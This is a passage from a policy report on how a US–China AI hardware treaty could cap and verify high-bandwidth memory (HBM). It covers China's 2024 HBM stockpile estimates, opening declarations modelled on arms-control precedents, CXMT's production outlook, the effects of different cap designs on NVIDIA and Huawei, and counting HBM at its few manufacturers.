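They may still help some parties sooner than others. Companies that keep their models private could save memory in ways that no rival or inspector knows about. The savings also help a party more if it has plenty of arithmetic capacity and little memory, since methods such as MLA save memory by doing more arithmetic. Even equal gains would be a problem for a treaty like MIRI's draft, which aims to hold all parties below a dangerous level of ability.

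### Could the parties review the cap?

A treaty could also respond by lowering its cap on a schedule. MIRI's draft and the Senate bill both allow thresholds to be revised, but reviews would have to be frequent.

The Senate bill's first update would be at least two years away. With savings of two- to eightfold a year, a cap would loosen 4- to 64-fold in two years. Savings also come in jumps. DeepSeek cut the cache to a quarter of its size between V4-Flash in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September, so even a yearly review could lag well behind.

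Faster reviews would face a harder problem because the chips already exist. To offset fourfold erosion, the parties would have to cut permitted memory by 75% every year. Even twofold erosion would require them to halve it each year. If chips last five years, only about a fifth of a stock of constant size wears out each year, so owners would have to destroy or shut down working hardware. A cap on yearly production would avoid this, but the existing stock would keep becoming more useful as software improved.

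The parties would also need to agree on the rate. An independent laboratory could measure how many gigabytes the best public model needs to serve a fixed workload at a fixed score, and the treaty could tie the cap to that number. The measurement would not cover private methods, and each government would have a reason to dispute any result that reduced the number of chips it could have.

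## China's 2024 HBM stockpile and the opening declaration

If a treaty capped each state's total memory, China would have trouble writing its opening declaration, because its companies bought millions of HBM stacks in 2024, before the US control on HBM took effect at the end of that year. Published estimates of these purchases range from 11.4 million to 13 million stacks.

### Where the estimates come from

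Chinese firms began buying HBM long before the rule. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, Reuters, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been stocking up on Samsung's HBM since early 2024. One of the article's sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. According to Asia Times, most of these buyers wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the newest type.

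In April 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributed the 13 million stacks to China as a whole rather than Huawei alone. It reported that Samsung had shipped 11.4 million of them directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US control and its enforcement. The rest came from other suppliers and through indirect routes.

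The two figures therefore come from one estimate, and only the larger includes the 1.6 million stacks that did not come directly from Samsung. They began to seem to conflict when news items such as TechPowerUp's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* (2025) repeated only the smaller figure.

AI Frontiers reaches 13 million stacks by a different sum. It adds the 7 million from the final month to 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had bought earlier, and attributes them all to Samsung. SemiAnalysis puts Samsung's earlier direct shipments at only 4.4 million. The 1.6 million difference equals the number of stacks from other routes, so AI Frontiers probably started from the same estimate and combined the suppliers.

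Epoch AI also uses 13 million. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei, although in one note it attributes the whole amount to Huawei. The agreement between these publishers adds little confidence, because they seem to rely on the same original count.

Epoch AI assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, which makes the stockpile 208 PB. That equals the memory of 2.6 million H100s and is more than the 182 PB in all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If a tenth of the stacks held 24 GB instead, the total would be about 10 PB higher.

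### Following the stacks into chips

Epoch AI estimates how much of Huawei's share was left at the start of 2026. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (four stacks each) and 610,000 910Cs (eight stacks each), and assumes that 80% of packages work. The calculation is

stacks left = stacks received − (stacks in working chips ÷ packaging yield)

Huawei's 80% share is 10.4 million stacks, and the working chips contain 6.08 million. At an 80% yield, making those chips used 7.6 million stacks, of which about 1.5 million ended up in failed packages. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

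The result is sensitive to every input. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Stacks used | Stacks left | 910Cs they could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| China received 11.4 million stacks | 7.6 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 70% of packages work | 8.7 million | 1.7 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei built 300,000 910Cs | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | 590,000 |
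| All 13 million went to Huawei | 7.6 million | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

The 70% yield is AI Frontiers' figure for Chinese AI chips. The lower production figure comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg report. Citing that report, IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis put 2025 output at 653,000. Epoch AI's figure of 610,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's but isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI takes Huawei's chip volumes from outside analysts.

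These production figures differ by the equivalent of about 3 million stacks, nearly twice the difference between the two stockpile figures. So an inspector would learn more from Huawei's production records than from finding out whether China bought 11.4 million or 13 million stacks.

Epoch AI's model also covers only Huawei's share of the stockpile. The other 20%, 2.6 million stacks or 42 PB, went to other Chinese companies, and none of these accounts shows what happened to it after that.

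### Smuggled memory and the evidence from 2026

Some foreign HBM has reached China since the control took effect. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the published monthly revenues of two distributors that analysts suspect of involvement. It treats revenue above their normal level as income from smuggling, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each, and assigns 80% to Huawei. By this estimate, Huawei got enough smuggled memory in 2025 for about 150,000 910Cs. It could then have saved the same amount of its old stock for 2026, which would raise that year's possible 910C output from 280,000 to 430,000. For 2026, the same method gives enough smuggled memory for 80,000 of the newer 950DTs.

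Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and a different price assumption alone could change it a great deal. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If that unit is a 24 GB stack, the price is about $170 per gigabyte. Distributors surely receive less than the street price, but if they charged even $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. The Information also said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear.

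Several reports from 2026 fit Epoch AI's expectation that the stockpile would run out that year:

- Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that buyers had taken all available 910Cs.
- The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September that a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.
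- Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.
- In the same month, Stan reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT.

The last report is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old stacks would not suit a new flagship. Epoch AI notes that 16 GB HBM2E stacks don't even fit the 950DT. China could therefore be short of modern HBM while still holding a large stock of the older kind.

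Prices and sold-out chips can't show how much of the stockpile remains, because they would look the same if Huawei were holding back two million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and that forecast date has already slipped once.

### What an undeclared reserve could support

Suppose China declared 11.4 million stacks but had actually received 13 million. The undeclared 1.6 million would hold about 26 PB, enough for 200,000 910Cs, or 160,000 if a fifth of the packages failed.

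Patel and colleagues put a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips at 300,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 780 TFLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 160,000 of the chips would match the arithmetic throughput of about 126,000 H100s. If they reached the same share of their peak throughput as the H100s in *Deep Ignorance*, they could repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training in less than two days. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest run when MIRI published its draft treaty, would take them about 82 days.

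Training on Huawei's chips has been harder than this calculation implies. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA because it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. At half the assumed efficiency, training would take more than five months instead of 82 days.

These chips are better suited to answering users. In groups of sixteen, 160,000 910Cs could run 10,000 copies of V4 Pro. By the method used earlier, each copy could serve 1,000 people at once in short conversations, at up to 64 tokens a second per person, so all the copies together could serve ten million people at once.

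A reserve of loose stacks would provide none of this immediately. Huawei would also need about 400,000 processor dies and months of packaging work. The finished chips would then be hard to hide if Huawei put them in one place. For satellite detection, Koopmanschap and Barten assume about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the chips would draw more than 120 megawatts, twelve times the size that satellites reliably detect.

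A reserve of this size would be a minor violation of an agreement that capped each side at millions of H100-equivalents, but a serious violation of MIRI's much stricter draft.

### What the declaration would need

A credible declaration would account for all the HBM received. The table does this for Huawei's share of the stockpile, using Epoch AI's estimates for the start of 2026.

| Entry | Stacks | Memory | Records that could support it |
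|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10.4 million | 166 PB | Purchase contracts, payments, customs files, suppliers' shipments |
| In working chips | 6.1 million | 97 PB | Serial numbers, sales records, visits to data centres |
| Lost in packaging | 1.5 million | 24 PB | Factory logs and the broken parts themselves |
| Still loose | 2.8 million | 45 PB | A count in the warehouse |

Inspectors could count the loose stacks and check a sample of the chips. The scrap would be the hardest entry to verify, because in 2025 nobody had a reason to keep broken packages for a future treaty. If 80% of Huawei's packages had worked and it declared 70%, the declared totals would still balance, but 1.1 million usable stacks would be recorded as scrap. After normal losses, those stacks would be enough for about 110,000 more 910Cs.

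An inspector could check the total China declared in the first entry against Samsung's records, which should show what the company shipped to China, when and to whom, and then ask about any difference. Patel and colleagues say that some of Samsung's Chinese customers passed their stacks on to Huawei, so the records would not show who ended up with them. That matters little for a national cap, which only needs China's total.

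The same check would miss stacks that reached China by other routes. These made up about 12% of the stockpile by SemiAnalysis's figures, or 1.6 million stacks, the same number as in the example above. A smuggled stack would appear in its maker's books as a sale to someone in another country. China would also be reluctant to declare such stacks if doing so exposed the people who supplied them. The parties could agree to accept a declared stack without asking how it arrived, and not to use the declarations in export-control prosecutions. The United States might find that hard to accept, but otherwise the declaration would leave out everything China acquired illegally.

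A treaty between the United States and China could not oblige Samsung, a South Korean company, to disclose its records. South Korea would have to join the treaty or pass a law requiring disclosure. Samsung would also want to keep its prices and customers secret from rivals such as Micron, so the records would have to go to an inspectorate instead of the American government.

Suppliers' records would also reveal whether a party had declared too much. If the treaty let each side keep a fixed share of what it declared, a party could get a larger allowance by overstating its holdings. The parties would also have an incentive to buy more HBM during the negotiations, as Chinese firms did in December 2024, when they took in more than half of their stockpile. Negotiators could remove that incentive by basing allowances on holdings at a date before the talks became public.

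### How arms-control treaties handled opening declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, gives each new member 30 days to declare the location, quantity and contents of its chemical weapons. Members must also declare any chemical weapons they have transferred or received since 1946. Inspectors can therefore compare the sender's account with the receiver's, even for weapons that no longer exist. An HBM treaty could similarly require each party to declare the stacks it had sent or received since a date before the stockpiling began.

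New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, required both to exchange data on their missiles, launchers and bombers within 45 days. They updated the data every six months and gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, which inspectors could read on site and compare with the database. The industry standard for HBM2 already has each stack store a serial number, so the parties to an AI hardware treaty would not have to invent a marking system.

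The two governments had also been counting each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite for decades, so neither depended on the other's word for the basic numbers. Inspectors cannot count HBM stacks from space, so they would have to rely on suppliers' records for much of their count.

Even careful and honest accounts don't balance perfectly. In 1996, the US Department of Energy published a history of the country's plutonium since the 1940s. The government had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes. Of the gap between its records and its stores, 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of the total, had no specific explanation beyond causes such as measurement and recording errors. The same share of 13 million stacks would be about 330,000, enough for some 40,000 910Cs. Stacks are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in pipes and waste tanks, so a treaty could reasonably require a smaller error for everything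 except the scrap.

Iraq's declaration of its biological weapons did not match its suppliers' records. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq denied having made biological ones. UN inspectors then gathered sales information from foreign suppliers of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, a few months after the inspectors reported the gap, Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons.

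The inspectors never resolved some other gaps in Iraq's accounts, and several governments took these gaps as signs of hidden stocks. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no such stocks. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept too little proof. A Chinese company that threw away its broken stacks in 2025 would similarly be unable to prove that they had ever been broken. The treaty would need to specify in advance the largest unexplained difference the parties would tolerate and what would happen if a difference exceeded that limit.

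### Loose stacks and stacks inside chips

The declaration should list loose and mounted stacks separately, but there is a good case for counting both at full capacity towards the same cap. Otherwise a party could store loose stacks outside the cap and mount them on processors when it wanted more chips. People can also remove stacks from a package, although Stan reports that many crack or warp.

Arms treaties differ on whether they cover separate components and stored weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as the toxic chemical, the munition or the specialised equipment, "together or separately". New START limited the warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage, and the United States and Russia each kept a large reserve they could have loaded later. A party to an HBM treaty could turn stored stacks into usable chips within months.

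Some loose stacks will be lost in packaging, which is an argument for counting each one as less than a mounted stack. At an 80% yield, the 45 PB of loose stacks in Epoch AI's estimate would become 36 PB in working chips. But a discount would reward any party that understated its yield. Applying the rule for broken chips in MIRI's draft to stacks would avoid this problem and give factories a reason to keep their scrap.

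Loose stacks would also need stricter storage rules, because they are easy to hide. A stack is less than a millimetre high and covers roughly 100 to 125 mm², so 1.6 million of them would fill about a fifth of a cubic metre, not counting trays. The treaty could require each party to keep loose stacks in a few declared warehouses and limit them to about three months of production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, and at that rate the limit would be about 1.1 million stacks.

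## CXMT's HBM and the unequal effect of an equal cap

Once the 2024 stockpile is gone, Chinese chip designers will depend on smuggled HBM and on whatever Chinese factories can make, which in late 2026 was very little. An equal yearly limit on HBM for the United States and China would therefore restrict only American chips at first. It could restrict both sides by 2028 if Chinese production grows as fast as analysts forecast.

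### What Chinese factories can make

Among Chinese companies, CXMT is the closest to producing HBM in quantity. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said volume production could follow in 2027.

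In October, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Standard that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, according to The Investor.

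At a 25% yield, CXMT has to process 2.8 wafers to get as many good parts as SK Hynix gets from one. CXMT's wafers may also hold less memory even before yield losses. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) cites an analyst at the bank Macquarie who estimates that CXMT's process for ordinary DRAM produces about 65% as much memory per wafer as the industry's leading processes. If the same were true of HBM, CXMT would need more than four wafers for each of SK Hynix's.

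Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate yield in two stages for CXMT's earlier product, an eight-die stack of HBM3. They assume that 35% of the DRAM dies pass their tests and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, so about 25% of the original silicon ends up in working HBM. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies, have to meet stricter requirements, and can crack or warp during stacking.

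CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM earned CXMT an operating margin of about 70% in early 2026. The prospectus for its share sale in July does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM. China's HBM output will therefore depend partly on a political decision about how many DRAM wafers to divert, out of the roughly 350,000 a month that CXMT should have by the end of 2026.

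Other Chinese companies are further behind:

- XMC, a chip factory in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced anything.
- Fujian Jinhua makes DRAM on older equipment. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described it in January as working on HBM2E with improving yields, mainly for testing and niche uses. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that it did not appear to make HBM.
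- SwaySure is building a DRAM line in Shenzhen with much coarser circuitry than CXMT's. The analyst Jim Handy doubts that the line could make HBM.
- Huawei has its own HBM brands but no memory factory. A treaty would need to put the duty to declare HBM on whoever manufactures it, since Huawei's brand does not identify the factory.

### Forecasts that now look too high

Most forecasts of CXMT's progress have been too optimistic. In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* cited a SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. A month later, Digitimes reported that CXMT would start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware now puts the plant's opening at the end of 2026.

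The highest forecast came in February 2026, when Wccftech relayed a Korean newspaper's report that CXMT would give 20% of its capacity, about 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM3. By April, Korean media doubted the schedule, as Tsai reported in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. Edaily attributed the delay to low yields and trouble with the vertical connections between the dies. The 60,000 figure is clearly too high for 2026, since CXMT was preparing for only limited production in October.

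Wang and colleagues made a more cautious forecast in June. They estimated that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would devote 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. TrendForce cites a source who expects Micron, the smallest of the three leading HBM makers by revenue, to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

The figure of 30,000 for 2026 now looks doubtful too, though nobody has disproved it. It is a count of wafers entering the factory, and their memory reaches finished chips about five months later, so CXMT could have raised its wafer starts in late 2026 with little of the added memory in finished chips by November. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are harder to judge. CXMT's HBM3 ran late, but the company sampled HBM3E before 2027, the year Digitimes had given for finishing its development. Wang and colleagues had suggested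 that CXMT might skip HBM3.

### NVIDIA and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM

Epoch AI used the June forecast to compare NVIDIA's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. Its baseline leaves out the old stockpile, smuggled HBM and the Ascend 950PR, so it shows what China could sustain from its own HBM factories.

The model calculates each HBM maker's output in usable gigabytes from the number of wafers it processes, a five-month delay before they become chips, and a yield. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028, and all of XMC's, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's. NVIDIA gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028. The model divides each company's gigabytes by the memory per chip to get the number of chips, then uses that number to calculate arithmetic throughput and bandwidth.

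Epoch AI then splits the gap between the two companies into factors:

arithmetic gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in arithmetic per gigabyte

In 2026, NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so its total arithmetic capacity is nearly 200 times Huawei's. In 2028, the factors are 11 and about 9, so the total is about 100 times Huawei's. NVIDIA's bandwidth per gigabyte is 0.96 times Huawei's in 2026 and 2.9 times in 2028, so its total bandwidth is 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

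The table shows the quantities behind these ratios. Huawei's 23 PB in 2026 is the memory of the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's model. The 270 PB for 2028 is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that ten times Huawei's domestic supply would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. NVIDIA's HBM is calculated from the ratios.

| | Huawei, 2026 | NVIDIA, 2026 | Huawei, 2028 | NVIDIA, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
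| Usable HBM | 23 PB | 1,700 PB | 270 PB | 3,000 PB |
| Arithmetic, H100-equivalents | 0.12 million | 23 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Bandwidth, H100-bandwidth-equivalents | 0.3 million | 20 million | 2.8 million | 90 million |
| H100-equivalents per PB | 5,300 | 14,000 | 3,600 | 33,000 |

Much of the remaining memory gap in 2028 comes from a difference in wafer supply. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's 100,000 wafers a month to be 12% of the world's HBM wafers that year, which implies a total of about 830,000. Based on Epoch AI's shares, NVIDIA would get the HBM from about 370,000 of them and Huawei from about 75,000, a fivefold difference. The rest of the elevenfold gap presumably comes from lower Chinese yields and from the five-month lag, which reduces a fast-growing producer's output more than a slow-growing one's.

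The gap in arithmetic per gigabyte widens because of changes to both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips. NVIDIA's main chip for 2028, the Rubin Ultra, should have far faster processors than today's chips but no more memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 should have twice the arithmetic throughput of the 950DT, but three times the memory of the 96 GB version that Epoch AI assumes for 2026.

Epoch AI's 2026 figures for Huawei are probably too high. The 240,000 950DTs would need 960,000 Chinese HBM stacks, four per chip, and by November no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume. If only a quarter of those stacks reached finished chips in 2026, NVIDIA would have about 290 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and nearly 800 times the arithmetic throughput.

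The 2028 figures depend on a chip that NVIDIA has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. If all of NVIDIA's 2028 chips were Rubin Ultras with the processors Epoch AI assumes, its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte would be about 12-fold at 192 GB and a little over twofold at 1 TB. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in total arithmetic is more than 20-fold, even at the extremes of its estimates.

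These are peak speeds on paper. Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's, so the difference in completed work is probably larger.

### Four caps, applied to 2026 and 2028

The next table applies four possible yearly caps on HBM to these figures, with NVIDIA and Huawei representing the two countries. This is a large simplification, because other designers in both countries also use HBM and NVIDIA sells chips around the world. The calculation assumes that each company uses as much of its allowance as it can and builds the chips Epoch AI expects. Each gap is the arithmetic throughput NVIDIA would add that year divided by the amount Huawei would add.

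| Yearly cap | Allowance for NVIDIA and Huawei | Restricted in 2026 | Gap in 2026 | Restricted in 2028 | Gap in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Unlimited | Neither | 200 times | Neither | 100 times |
| Equal ceiling | 100 PB each | NVIDIA | 12 times | Both | 9 times |
| Freeze at 2026 output | 1,700 PB and 23 PB | Neither | 200 times | Both | 660 times |
| Both cut 2026 output by half | 840 PB and 12 PB | Both | 200 times | Both | 660 times |
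| Fixed ratio of 5 to 1 | 500 PB and 100 PB | NVIDIA | 60 times | Both | 45 times |

#### An equal ceiling

A ceiling of 100 PB for each company would cut NVIDIA's HBM by 94% in 2026, while Huawei would have enough HBM to use less than a quarter of its allowance. In 2028, the ceiling would cut NVIDIA's HBM by 97% and Huawei's by 63%, compared with no ceiling. Any ceiling between 23 PB and 270 PB would likewise restrict only NVIDIA in 2026 and both companies in 2028. A ceiling of 500 PB would restrict only NVIDIA in both years.

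Equal memory would still leave NVIDIA far ahead in arithmetic. In 2028, 100 PB would be enough for NVIDIA chips equivalent to 3.3 million H100s, or Huawei chips equivalent to about 360,000. At the efficiency that *Deep Ignorance* reported for H100s, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about three days on a full year's allowance of NVIDIA chips and about 29 days on Huawei's. The gap would be smaller for answering users, because decode depends mostly on bandwidth, and NVIDIA would have 2.9 times Huawei's bandwidth at equal capacity.

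Both companies could also change their designs to fit the cap. If Huawei put 96 GB on each Ascend 960 instead of 288 GB, NVIDIA's lead would shrink from ninefold to about threefold. But Huawei would need three times as many processors to use up its 100 PB, and SMIC would have to make them. NVIDIA could also reduce its memory per chip, and because it can get more processors than Huawei, it is better placed to compete on arithmetic per gigabyte.

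#### A freeze and equal percentage cuts

A freeze at 2026 levels would not reduce Huawei's or NVIDIA's HBM supply in 2026. After that, it would cut Huawei's supply by a much larger percentage, because Chinese production is starting from almost nothing. In 2028, Huawei would have 91% less HBM than it would without the freeze, and NVIDIA would have 44% less. NVIDIA's faster processors would then widen the gap in arithmetic from 200 times to about 660 times.

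The parties would also argue about what counted as China's 2026 level. If it included stockpiled and smuggled HBM, Huawei's new chips that year would contain about 86 PB instead of 23 PB, and the gap in 2028 would be about 180-fold. If it counted only Chinese-made HBM and CXMT had made a quarter of what Epoch AI assumed, Huawei's allowance would be about 6 PB.

Equal percentage cuts have the same problem because they preserve the starting ratio between the two sides. Negotiators could instead cut each side's forecast output by the same percentage, which would leave the 2028 gap at 100 times. They would then have to agree on a forecast, and the record on CXMT suggests that would be hard.

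#### A fixed ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also used a fixed ratio, limiting the total battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers saw the lower figure as an insult. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The 5 to 1 ratio in the table is much more unequal than Japan's, although it would allow Huawei more than four times the HBM it could use in 2026.

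An HBM ratio that gave both sides equal arithmetic capacity would have to favour China. Huawei would need 2.7 times as much HBM as NVIDIA on the 2026 figures and about nine times on the 2028 figures, so the parties would have to revise the ratio with every generation of chips. They would also have to apply it to allowances rather than actual production. If NVIDIA could use no more than five times what Huawei actually used, China could cut American output by reducing its own.

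#### Bandwidth and wafers

An equal cap on bandwidth would leave a smaller and steadier gap than an equal cap on capacity. NVIDIA's lead in arithmetic divided by its lead in bandwidth is 2.8 in 2026 and 3.1 in 2028, so the same bandwidth allowance would give NVIDIA about three times Huawei's arithmetic in both years. NVIDIA's processors are improving much faster than its memory capacity but only slightly faster than its bandwidth. China would therefore do better under a bandwidth cap, which would also be simpler for both sides to defend over several years.

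An equal cap on HBM wafers would be harder on China. At the yields Reuters reported, SK Hynix gets about 2.8 times as much working HBM from each wafer as CXMT. NVIDIA also leads in arithmetic per gigabyte, and the two advantages together would give it about 7.6 times Huawei's arithmetic from the same number of wafers in 2026. NVIDIA's advantage would shrink as CXMT's yields improved.

### What each government could argue

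Neither government appears to have taken a public position on a memory cap, so the arguments below are this report's own analysis, based on the figures above.

The best American argument for a cap is that export controls cannot limit memory that China makes for itself. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China processes two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. On Epoch AI's assumptions about those chips, they would contain roughly 1,100 to 1,700 PB of HBM, about as much as all the chips NVIDIA makes in 2026. A cap agreed before then could prevent that growth, and American chips would still do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

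Washington could object that a cap would require it to make concessions in exchange for a limit on China that already exists. An equal ceiling of 100 PB would cut the American lead in new arithmetic capacity from about 200 times to 12 times in 2026, while China would not have to give up any chips made with Chinese HBM. Every delay at CXMT strengthens this argument, because low yields restrict China at no cost to American companies. A freeze would suit Washington far better, but Beijing would have little reason to sign one.

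An equal ceiling would immediately remove most of the American lead, and China would give up nothing in 2026. It would also be easy to defend in China, since both countries would have the same limit. CXMT would not lose much business, because it earns more from ordinary DRAM. If the cap covered only HBM, it would probably also exclude the 950PR.

The Chinese argument against a cap is that it would start to hurt just as China became able to make HBM in quantity. Huawei makes up for weaker processors by building more chips, which need more memory. A cap of 100 PB a year would cut its HBM by 63% in 2028 and by more than 90% in Epoch AI's scenario for 2030. American chips would still do several times as much arithmetic with the same allowance.

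A cap would also go against China's efforts to make its own memory. According to The Korea Times, Beijing requires state-backed users to buy Chinese components. In November 2026, *China's memory chipmakers may lead game of innovation*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, argued that the growth of Chinese memory makers would add capacity and help ease global shortages. It was about the memory industry in general and did not discuss a cap on HBM.

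The two governments would also want a cap at different times. China could accept an equal cap most easily while it makes little HBM, but the United States would gain least from one then. By 2028, a cap would limit Chinese production, so the United States would get something in return, but China would have new factories to protect. Negotiators could try to resolve this with a cap that starts high and falls each year. A cap that fell from 1,000 PB to 200 PB, for example, would restrict American chips from the start and Chinese chips only once it dropped below what China could make.

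## Counting HBM at its few makers

The natural place to count HBM under any yearly cap is the factory, since three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

The shares change quickly. Samsung's was 21% one quarter earlier and 15% a year earlier, so a treaty that divided an allowance by past shares would soon be out of date. They are also shares of revenue, so they are only a rough guide to who made the most gigabytes.

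### Where the factories are

| Maker | Revenue share, Q2 2025 | Revenue share, Q2 2026 | Main HBM sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Cheonan, South Korea |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | Taiwan and Singapore |

More than 80% of HBM revenue therefore goes to two companies that make their HBM in South Korea. SK Hynix is also building a stacking plant in Indiana, which it plans to open in 2028.

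The number of sites is growing. SK Hynix was reportedly negotiating orders in November for more machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4 (권, 2026, *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*). The machines would probably go to P&T6, an old factory in Cheongju, and could add more than 20,000 wafers a month if SK Hynix used the whole building. According to a September report, Micron used 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2025 and expects to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026 (권, 2026, *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*).

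### What an inspector could count at each step

HBM production starts in a DRAM factory, which prints memory circuits on silicon wafers. An inspector could count the wafers that go in, but most of them are not for HBM. TrendForce estimates that HBM will take about 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 and 30% a year later. The total wafer count therefore sets only a loose upper limit on HBM output. To count only the HBM wafers, inspectors would have to check which circuit pattern each wafer carries, inside the most secretive part of the factory.

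The factory then etches holes through the silicon and fills them with metal to connect the layers vertically. Patel and colleagues explain that the industry quotes HBM capacity in wafers through this step because its equipment is the main thing a DRAM factory has to add. Counting wafers at this step would come close to the number of HBM wafers, but it would miss those used for the top die of each stack, which needs no holes. A count of 11,000 wafers could mean about 12,000 in all for stacks of twelve dies, or 12,600 for stacks of eight. The count would also include some wafers for large server memory modules, which use the same kind of connections.

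Next, the factory glues each wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies. Counting thinned wafers mostly repeats the previous count. The useful evidence at this stage is the test record for each die, since the factory tries to stack only good dies. These records show the front-end yield, the number the companies least want to share.

Every HBM stack is built on a single base die. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* describes how the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC prepared to make them. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so TSMC's delivery records would give inspectors an upper limit on SK Hynix's HBM4 output without relying on SK Hynix's own records. This check wouldn't work for Samsung, which makes its own base dies.

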